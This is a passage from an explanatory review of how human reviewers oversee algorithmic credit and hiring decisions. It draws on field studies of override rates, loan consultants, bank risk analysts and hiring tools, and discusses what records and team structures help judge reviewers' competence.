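The lending studies seem to disagree about difficult cases. The suppliers helped most with customers about whom little was known, but *Rise of the Machines* (Jansen, Nguyen and Shams, 2025) found that human underwriters did about as well as an algorithm on simple, low-risk loans and fell behind on riskier and more complex ones. In this randomised experiment in car lending, the algorithm earned 10.2% more profit than the underwriters and had a 6.8% lower default rate. The experiment compared underwriters with the algorithm and did not let them override it.

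The results are consistent with each other if "difficult" can mean either complicated or thin. A complicated file might show four existing loans, two jobs and a string of late payments. All the facts are there, and software is good at combining them. A thin file has few facts, such as that of a new café with no accounts and no credit history. Both kinds feel hard to a credit officer, but the officer has an obvious advantage only with the thin file, because he or she can visit the café or ring its suppliers and learn something the software doesn't know.

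More information can help with a complicated file if the software also explains its result. *1 + 1 > 2?* (Lu and Zhang) reports a field experiment at an Asian microloan company, where evaluators made better decisions and showed less gender bias when they had both a large amount of information and the machine's explanations. *The Power of Disagreement* (Wang, Zhang and Lu, 2025) reports the loan experiment that ASU News covered. Loan officers made fairer and more accurate decisions when they were encouraged to evaluate the AI's recommendations critically instead of accepting them automatically.

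### A score that worked before anyone saw it

A score can also affect how people use what they already know. *The Incentive Effect of Scores* (Paravisini and Schoar, 2015) tested this at BancaMia, a Colombian bank that makes small loans to small businesses. Few of its borrowers have audited accounts, so loan officers collect financial information themselves. An officer might estimate a restaurant's sales by counting the tables it serves at lunch and multiplying by the price of a meal. A committee that includes the officer and the branch manager then decides on the loan.

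The bank had commissioned a score that predicted default from information the officers already collected. In eight branches, the researchers randomly divided applications into three groups. Committees decided applications in the first group without a score and those in the second with one. For the third, they recorded a provisional decision, then saw the score and could revise it.

Without a score, committees failed to reach a decision on 11% of applications, and either passed them to a regional manager or sent the officer back for more information. The score reduced such cases by about 42%. In the third group, three-quarters of the improvement came before the committee saw the score. Committees almost never changed a provisional decision after seeing it.

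The score's content can't explain that part of the improvement. Knowing that a score was coming seems to have made committees more willing to use what they knew. Paravisini and Schoar couldn't establish why, but members may have wanted to look like good judges of credit. The eight branches also had fewer defaults and higher profits than similar branches without scores. That comparison was not randomised, but it gives no sign that committees stopped using their local knowledge.

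A bank that counted only how often committees changed their minds after seeing the score would have concluded that it had almost no effect.

### What an override rate can't show

Override rates are easy to count and hard to interpret. In this invented example, three reviewers each see 1,000 recommendations and override 20.

| | Wrong recommendations | Errors corrected | Sound recommendations overturned | Errors after review |
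|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good system, skilled reviewer | 20 | 18 | 2 | 4 |
| Good system, careless reviewer | 20 | 0 | 20 | 40 |
| Poor system, idle reviewer | 100 | 10 | 10 | 100 |

All three reviewers have an override rate of 2%. The first removes most of the errors, the second doubles them, and the third makes no difference. Reviewers can also put in less effort when the software is good. Dell'Acqua found that recruiters spent less time on each application when their tools were more accurate. The time spent on a file isn't conclusive either, because an expert may need only a minute to see that a recommendation is sound.

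High override rates are just as ambiguous. Officers at the Chinese lender often approved loans that the AI had advised against. But the company had brought officers back partly to reach customers whom data alone described poorly, so some of these overrides were what the officers were there to do.

Outcomes help in judging overrides, but a lender sees them only for overrides that lead to a loan (the selective labels problem). An officer whose main skill is spotting bad loans may therefore leave almost no evidence of that skill.

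Many overrides also change the loan instead of reversing the decision. BancaMia's committees rejected only 0.3% of the applications they decided without a score, but they changed the amount on 92% of the loans they approved. If a committee halves a loan and the borrower repays, the cut may have prevented a default or may have been unnecessary.

Reviewers don't all see the same kind of case. Suppose a specialist receives files with an average predicted default rate of 12%, and 10% of the loans the specialist approves default. A colleague receives files with an average predicted rate of 4%, and 5% of the approved loans default. The specialist has twice the default rate but may well be the better judge. The fairest way to compare them is to assign files at random, as the Chinese lender did.

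### What to log

To measure a reviewer's competence, a bank or employer needs more than a list of overrides.

| What to record | What it helps to establish |
|---|---|
| The recommendation, score, cut-off, software version and input data | What the reviewer was judging |
| The reviewer's own decision before seeing the recommendation, for a random sample | Whether the reviewer can judge a case without the software |
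| The reason for each override and the source of the fact behind it | Whether the software had already counted that fact |
| Withdrawn applications and declined job offers | Whether the reviewer chose the override |
| Doubts about recommendations the reviewer accepted | Whether the reviewer can tell stronger cases from weaker ones |
| Outcomes, measured on the same schedule for everyone | Whether the decisions turned out well |

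BancaMia's third group is a good model for the blind reviews in the second row. A bank could ask for a provisional decision on one file in 20, chosen at random, before showing the recommendation. If an officer's blind decisions often differ from the system's but the final ones almost never do, the officer is probably deferring to the system. The bank can then check the outcomes to see whether deferring is wise. But BancaMia's committees worked differently when they knew a score was coming, so officers may decide better in blind reviews than they usually do.

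Recording doubts takes less effort and produces evidence even when nobody overrides the software. Suppose an officer approves 400 loans, each with a predicted default rate of 8%, and marks 100 of them as doubtful. If 14 of the doubtful loans (14%) and 18 of the other 300 (6%) go bad, the officer seems to have noticed differences in risk that the software's identical predictions didn't reflect. If both rates were 8%, the doubts would not have helped predict defaults. This comparison tests the officer's judgment only on approved loans, not on those the officer refused.

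To learn whether an officer's refusals were right, the bank would have to make some of the loans anyway. It could randomly choose 100 loans that the system approved and the officer wanted to refuse. If 20 of them defaulted, the bank in the earlier example, which breaks even at a default rate of 11.8%, would lose $56,000. With so few loans, the true default rate could be anywhere from about 13% to 29%. That range is above the break-even rate, so the result would be just enough to show that refusing the loans was right. The experiment would also put some borrowers into debt that a competent officer had tried to keep them out of. A bank might reasonably limit it to small loans near the cut-off.

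The law can limit which records a log can keep. The Chinese lender had to discard its records of refused applicants for privacy reasons, so Chen and colleagues could not study them.

The reasons reviewers write for overrides need checking too. An employer learns little from "strong interview" but can check "has done this job for three years, which the CV parser missed". The more specific reason also helps whoever maintains the software. A loan officer who knows that the bank will count reasons may start writing whatever sounds most acceptable, so someone should compare a few of the written reasons with the files.

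### Learning from the outcome

Reviewers can also learn from the outcomes of their own decisions if they see them soon enough. This is clearly easier in lending, where Costello and colleagues could count a payment as late within a month and BancaMia measured default after six and twelve months. In BancaMia's control group, 3.3% of loans were in default at six months and 9.5% at twelve, so an officer who checked only at six months would have judged the loans too favorably.

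An officer learns little from a single default, because sound loans sometimes go bad. Suppose an officer overrides 20 refusals a year, and each of those borrowers has a 20% chance of default. In about one year in five, two or fewer will default, and the officer will look as good as a colleague whose borrowers have a 10% chance. The officers at the Chinese lender approved a median of 720 loans in 2024, many of them against the AI's advice, so they could have learned much faster. Mortgage underwriters who rarely override would need to pool their results with those of their colleagues.

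In July 2024 the Chinese lender began judging its officers on the default rate of the loans they approved, as well as the number. After that, information from conversations with borrowers added more to profits, and personal ties did less harm. But tiredness and the problems that Chen and colleagues attribute to algorithm aversion did more harm. The policy applied to every officer at once, so something else that changed that summer could explain the difference. The policy also gave officers a reason to care about defaults but didn't teach them to predict which loans would default.

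Recruiters get much less feedback to learn from. The managers in Hoffman and colleagues' study generally didn't supervise the people they hired, and most of the firms' records contained no measure of output. At Jobindex, about 15% of the people whom recruiters contacted replied that they were interested in the job. Jobindex trains its software on these replies, and its recruiters see them too, but they don't show whether the employer would have liked the candidate.

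Even when an employer rates everyone's performance, the ratings may be biased if supervisors know who was hired against the software's advice. They may watch those employees for mistakes or defend the choice to hire them. The employer could ask supervisors to rate every new employee after six months on the same few job-related questions, without seeing the original score. It could then show recruiters the results for groups of similar hires, such as everyone they chose despite a career gap. A recruiter who hires three people a year would still wait a long time for enough results to be useful, and might learn more from the whole department's combined records.

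## Interviews and observation inside banks and employers

Override records rarely show what a reviewer knew when making a decision, or whether a colleague knew something the reviewer didn't. Researchers can learn this by interviewing staff and sitting in on meetings, although they usually can't tell whether the decisions were right. In the lenders and employers they have studied, the knowledge needed to judge a recommendation was spread across several people, and the person who had to judge or explain it often lacked an important part.

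### Loan consultants who could not change the decision

Strich, Mayer and Fiedler (2021), in *What Do I Do in a World of Artificial Intelligence?*, studied a large German banking group that they call Main Finance. In 2019 they interviewed 39 of its loan consultants, 14 of its managers and 11 people at the company that supplied its lending software. The software, which they call CleverLoan, handled private loans of up to $100,000, mostly unsecured ones for things like cars and home improvements.

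The version of CleverLoan launched in 2017 made the loan decision and set the terms, whereas an earlier tool from the same supplier had only made recommendations, which consultants could change or ignore. With CleverLoan, consultants typed in the customer's details, got an answer within minutes and had to explain it, but couldn't change it. Their experience is more useful as evidence of what happens to consultants' knowledge of lending when a bank stops them from acting on it. It provides little evidence of how well reviewers perform, because the consultants weren't reviewing the decisions.

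Main Finance was losing customers to faster online banks and was short of qualified consultants. It also blamed high default rates on its consultants' inconsistent judgments. Strich and colleagues illustrate the old process with an invented customer, Tim, who wants $80,000 to renovate a house. Sarah, a consultant who has known Tim for years, notices an overdrawn account and an unpaid loan at another bank but approves the new loan because of their relationship. CleverLoan refuses it because Tim has too much debt.

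The software's answer may well be the better one. Friendship isn't evidence that someone will repay, and officers at the Chinese lender did worse with borrowers from their own home town. Strich and colleagues report that default rates fell and profits rose after Main Finance introduced CleverLoan, though they give no figures.

Consultants who used to make the decisions themselves felt the change as a loss, and one described the new role as "a data entry assistant". Those who had come from the service desk, or had only recently joined, were happier. The software let them do a job they wouldn't otherwise have qualified for. They explained results by following its guidelines, and they could end an argument by showing the customer the refusal on the screen. They could also ask the supplier questions by live chat, without their colleagues seeing what they didn't know.

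The experienced consultants found other uses for their knowledge. CleverLoan alerted them when a customer applied for a loan elsewhere, so they could invite the customer in and offer to combine the debts. They also spent more time selling other products, such as savings plans. None of this work involved checking whether CleverLoan's decisions were right.

Some consultants secretly overrode CleverLoan by working out which facts it didn't verify and changing them. The software refused anyone who had lived in Germany for less than six months, a rule the supplier's management had approved after data showed that recent arrivals defaulted more often. One consultant believed the limit was a year and described changing one year to two. The supplier didn't share the criteria, which could change, with anyone at the bank, so consultants had to guess them from the results.

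A false entry does more damage than an open override because it conceals the disagreement. If the customer repays, the records wrongly show that someone with two years' residence repaid, and the next version of the model is trained on that error. False entries can also be unfair. One consultant mentioned making one for a customer who seemed "nice", which doesn't help an equally good applicant who is shy.

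The supplier could see when a consultant changed an entry after a refusal. According to its former chief executive, it usually did nothing when only one consultant did this, but stepped in when it found a cluster of cases in one branch. The bank would bear any financial loss.

### Whether the consultants lost skill

"Deskilling" can mean that a job requires less skill, or that the people doing it lose skill they once had. Strich and colleagues have good evidence that the job came to require less, since former service staff could do it after a short course. Their evidence that people lost skill is much weaker. They interviewed consultants at a single point in time and didn't test anyone's ability to assess a loan. The experienced consultants insisted that they still knew more than the newcomers, who they said would be helpless if the system went offline, though they had an obvious interest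 in believing this.

"Unintended Consequences of Introducing AI Systems for Decision Making" (Mayer, Strich and Fiedler, 2020) covers the same bank. According to a summary by Benbya, Davenport and Pachidi in *Artificial Intelligence in Organizations* (2020), consultants found the system's decisions unpredictable, and senior managers thought employees had lost critical thinking and expertise. The paper recommends ensuring that staff can understand how a decision is made, and reconsidering the customer groups that the AI excludes. The managers' view is also an impression, not a measurement. Main Finance had automated the decisions partly because it distrusted its consultants' judgment, so its managers may overestimate how skilled the consultants used to be.

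Stronger evidence of lost skill comes from medicine. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced an AI tool for spotting growths in the bowel. Before the tool was introduced, the doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of examinations. Afterwards, they found one in 22.4% of the examinations they did without the tool. The two periods involved different patients, so the drop may have another cause. Spotting a growth on a video is also a very different skill from judging whether a borrower can repay a loan.

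The newer evidence from lending is indirect. The Chinese lender's officers added less value in industries they had rarely handled. This fits the idea that judgment depends on practice, but it doesn't show that officers get worse when they stop deciding. A bank could test this by having its consultants judge the same kind of old files every year and comparing their results with those of colleagues who still decide real cases.

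The greater danger may be that newcomers never learn to assess a loan. Strich and colleagues warn that errors in the system might go unnoticed if the staff who use it know too little to question it, and suggest that experienced employees train the others. BaFin, Germany's financial regulator, has found that some lenders fully automate instalment loans, mostly without employee involvement, but found none that fully automate building finance. A bank that automates its small loans may therefore still need people who can assess mortgages, but beginners would lose the simpler files they could practise on.

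### Front desks and risk analysts

At other German lenders, staff can still change some results. *Crediting Humans* (Züger, Mahlow and colleagues, 2025) examines what determines their influence over consumer loans of up to about €1 million. HIIG's account of the traffic-light process comes from this research.

Züger and colleagues mapped the people and software involved in the lending process and how they depended on each other. They started from published sources, then revised the map after a discussion with 13 experts and again after 13 interviews with 19 people. Ten of the 19 worked for lenders, in jobs ranging from management to auditing and IT. The others included people from SCHUFA, BaFin and debt advice services.

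Interviewing employees is a good way to find out who knows what and who is allowed to decide. It can't show how much any one factor matters here, because the researchers didn't watch loan decisions or compare their outcomes. Ten employees also can't represent every German lender.

Front-desk staff learn things that the application form has no field for. One adviser described a man who had accepted severance pay shortly before retiring. His pension would start in ten months and the severance pay was enough to live on until then, but the rating system treated him as having no income. Suppose he received €40,000 and his household needs €3,000 a month, including the new instalments. He would have €10,000 left when the pension starts. An adviser who knows to ask about the pension then only has to check that it will cover the instalments.

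The risk analyst can decide largely independently of the software, but depends on what is in the file. If nobody at the front desk writes down the severance pay, the analyst sees only that the applicant is unemployed. If the light is red instead of yellow, the analyst may never see the file. Züger and colleagues argue that recognising such cases and taking them out of the automated process is a separate role, which they call "special case handling". They also worry about online applications, where there may be no free-text box and no adviser to ask, so that only the applicant could notice that the form doesn't fit.

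Incentives affect both jobs. The bank that breaks even at a default probability of 11.8% can expect to make $120 by lending to an applicant with a 10% chance of default. But if the bank blames its analyst for every default and never praises the analyst for a repaid loan, approving this applicant carries a 10% chance of blame and no reward. The analyst may refuse the loan despite understanding the risk. Züger and colleagues add that staff who fear serious consequences for a mistake may be less willing to depart from the software's recommendation.

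The interviewees valued experience highly, but one adviser described how it can mislead. Colleagues in the credit department sometimes turned a customer down because the bank had once had a default in the same industry. If 5% of loans in every industry default, a bank with 20 loans in one industry has a 64% chance of at least one default there, so a single past default gives an analyst almost no information about the next applicant.

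Staff who worked closely with the software often lacked knowledge that their managers had. Managers could explain that the software followed fixed rules, but the staff called it AI. Züger and colleagues suggest appointing someone to oversee the whole process and keep passing on this kind of knowledge.

### How a hiring tool acquired its knowledge of the job

Knowledge of the job can also enter a system long before anyone reviews its output. For *Hiring Algorithms*, Van den Broek, Sergeeva and Huysman (2019) spent seven months at a consumer goods company with almost 200,000 employees, where they observed 110 meetings and 27 selection events. More than 10,000 people a year applied for the company's 100 trainee posts in Europe. From 2018, applicants played computer games that measured their traits, and software calculated a percentage match with the company's top performers.

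The company wanted the tool to remove human bias, but its HR team had identified the 40 top performers from their appraisal scores, which usually reflect managers' opinions. Those opinions were therefore part of every applicant's percentage, although nobody could tell this from the number.

Forty people is also a small sample. The vendor said it assessed more than 150 skills and traits. Even if none of them were related to performance, testing each at the usual 5% significance level would produce seven or eight differences by chance. The pilot found that the company's assessors tended to choose extraverts, while its top performers were less extraverted than its average employee. The HR team presented this to managers as an example of bias, which it may have been, but a sample of 40 is weak evidence for that.

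At first, HR staff rejected everyone below a single cut-off. They soon found that they could require a match of 85% for a popular management programme in Germany, but that a supply programme in Britain attracted too few applicants for such a high cut-off, and managers had hiring targets to meet. Different cut-offs for different programmes are reasonable, because applicants to one programme aren't competing with applicants to the other. HR staff also let some applicants through because they were only one point short, which is harder to defend unless staff knew something else in those applicants' favour.

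In one case, a sales manager wanted to hire an intern who had been rejected after scoring 30% on the assessment game. The manager had watched the intern do the work, which is surely better evidence than a game. The HR team defended the rejection for the sake of consistency, and it had a point, since most applicants had no manager to speak for them and managers can overrate people they like. But the company had no procedure for weighing the manager's evidence, and the human it kept in the loop at this stage was not the person who knew how the intern worked.

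The HR team later noticed that human assessors had rejected applicants with match scores of 92%. The team's manager questioned whether the tool worked, and the data scientists' manager questioned whether the human assessment did. They couldn't show who was right, because their figures compared the tool with the assessors but didn't compare either with performance in the job.

Some applicants had skipped the tool's filter because recruiters started using it at different times. The data scientists' manager complained that this spoiled the data. If the company had hired a few low scorers this way, their later performance would have been the best available evidence on whether low scores predicted poor performance. Monedo's loan approvals provided the same kind of evidence, though those borrowers were chosen purely at random.

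*When the Machine Meets the Expert* (2021), a two-year study by the same researchers, van den Broek, Sergeeva and Huysman, followed the developers of a hiring system at a large international organisation. The developers at first wanted to exclude the hiring experts because they believed the data would reveal what the experts had missed. They went back and forth between excluding and including expertise, and ended up combining machine learning with the experts' knowledge. Working on the system made both groups reflect on how they reached their conclusions.

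An expert who helps design the system can prevent some mistakes that a reviewer could only correct one at a time. For example, an HR specialist who knows that one department gives nearly everyone top marks can warn the developers not to treat its appraisals as a sign of talent. But no designer could have known about the intern, so the reviewer's knowledge is still necessary.

Reviewers also need to know what the designers have built into the tool. Several managers at the consumer goods company feared that it would select people who were all alike, and began looking for qualities it didn't measure. One checked whether candidates who took the lead also let others speak. This is a sensible way to divide the work, provided the managers are right about what the tool measures.

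### Employers who thought their managers were deciding

The ICO's *Recruitment rewired*, published in March 2026, covers more companies in less depth. It draws on evidence that over 30 employers gave the regulator between March 2025 and January 2026. The regulator concluded from this evidence that many employers were probably automating decisions they believed their managers were making.

The employers generally told managers to review the scores on a screen and pick candidates for the next stage. But according to the ICO, the employers couldn't consistently show what stopped managers from relying too heavily on the scores when there were many applications. The ICO frequently saw evidence that managers were unlikely to look at the scores or answers of low-scoring candidates.

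Managers and psychologists often help configure these tools. The ICO doesn't count this as human involvement in a decision, because it happens long before the application. Under this reading of UK law, an employer couldn't call a rejection a human decision just because its HR experts had helped design the scoring.

The ICO stresses that its findings come from voluntary engagement, not an audit. The worst employers may have declined to take part, or those that took part may have been unusually keen on automation, so the direction of any bias is unclear. The ICO also gives no number for "many". In its *Key findings*, it explains that it didn't name employers or tools and didn't look at outcomes. It therefore can't say how many of the neglected applications deserved an interview.

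The findings also don't show that the managers lacked competence, since knowing the job makes no difference to an application that nobody reads.

### Time, targets and authority

The ICO gives the example of a company that receives about 10,000 applications for 100 apprentice and graduate roles. At three minutes each, reading them all would take 500 hours, or more than 12 working weeks. A recruiter with one 40-hour week could spend 14 seconds on each application, or three minutes on each of 800.

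Suppose recruiters accept the software's recommendation for every application they don't read. A competent recruiter notices 70% of the wrong recommendations for the applications they do read, and a novice notices 40%.

| Time available | Share of applications read | All errors caught, competent recruiter | All errors caught, novice |
|---|---|---|---|
| One week | 8% | 5.6% | 3.2% |
| Two weeks | 16% | 11.2% | 6.4% |
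| Twelve and a half weeks | 100% | 70% | 40% |

The novice given two weeks catches more errors than the competent recruiter given one. An employer that sent the novice on a course instead of allowing another week would probably be disappointed, even if the course was excellent.

The table assumes that recruiters choose at random which applications to read. A recruiter who knows where the software tends to fail, such as on CVs in an unusual format, can catch many more errors. If half of all the errors are in the 800 applications that the competent recruiter picks, the catch rate rises from 5.6% to 35%. When time is short, knowing which applications to check may help more than being better at judging each one.

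Targets can also override good judgment. A recruiter under pressure to fill a programme may accept people they privately doubt, and an outsider looking at the results could mistake this for incompetence. The authority to change a decision matters even more. Training would have helped CleverLoan's users explain a refusal, but they still couldn't have reversed it.

A lack of authority may also reduce people's knowledge over time. A newer consultant at Main Finance said that because the system makes the decision, "you can't actually make mistakes". Someone who believes that has little reason to learn how to assess a loan.

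The interviews and observations can't separate these explanations, because the same people often lacked time, authority and information at once. An employer could start by giving reviewers a set of files with planted errors during ordinary work, and a similar set later with no time limit. If reviewers find the errors only when they have plenty of time, they already know enough, and the employer should change their workload before paying for training. If they miss the errors both times, lack of knowledge is a more likely cause.

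### Dividing the knowledge among a team

No single person in these organisations knew everything that bore on a decision.

| | Main Finance (Strich and colleagues) | German lenders (Züger and colleagues) | Consumer goods company (van den Broek and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who knew how the tool worked | A few people at the supplier | Managers and IT staff | Data scientists and the vendor |
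| Who knew lending or the job | Experienced consultants | Risk analysts | HR staff and business managers |
| Who might know facts missing from the data | Consultants | Front-desk staff | Managers who had worked with the applicant |
| Who could change a result | Nobody in the branch | Risk analysts, and front-desk staff in some exceptional cases | HR staff at the first stage, managers later |

Training every front-desk employee to understand the scoring rules and assess a complicated income would be expensive, and most would rarely use the knowledge. A team can divide the work instead. The front-desk employee records the severance pay, an IT specialist explains that the form doesn't count it as income, and the analyst decides whether the loan is affordable. Each needs to know only enough about the others' work to recognize when to ask them.

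Researchers differ somewhat on how best to connect such people. Züger and colleagues want someone to pass knowledge around the bank. VU Amsterdam's *Collaborative AI*, which summarises four years of research in organisations, warns that intermediaries between developers and users can create more barriers, especially when a system is complex. Both could be right, since an intermediary can easily explain that a credit system follows fixed rules but may garble an answer about a model that only its developers understand. Staff at Main Finance asked more questions once a live chat put them in direct contact with the supplier. But the supplier's staff had never met the customer, and newer consultants who used the chat to avoid looking ignorant missed a chance to learn from experienced colleagues.

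When two people oversee the same system, there is also a risk that neither feels responsible for the result, as Gaube and colleagues noticed. If two reviewers check every file and each independently catches 60% of the errors, together they catch 84%. If each relaxes because the other is there and catches only 35%, together they catch about 58%, slightly fewer than one careful reviewer would catch alone. Even if neither relaxes, a second reviewer with the same training may add little, because both will tend to miss the same errors.

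Both companies showed signs of this problem. The newer consultants at Main Finance referred unhappy customers to the system's decision, and the supplier tolerated some false entries whose cost would fall on the bank. At the consumer goods company, HR staff and data scientists each suspected the other's assessment was at fault.

A bank could reduce the risk by making one person responsible for each decision and entitling that person to prompt replies from everyone else. In the severance case, that person would be the analyst. The front-desk employee would be responsible for recording what the customer said, and the IT specialist for adding a field to the form if more customers had the same problem.
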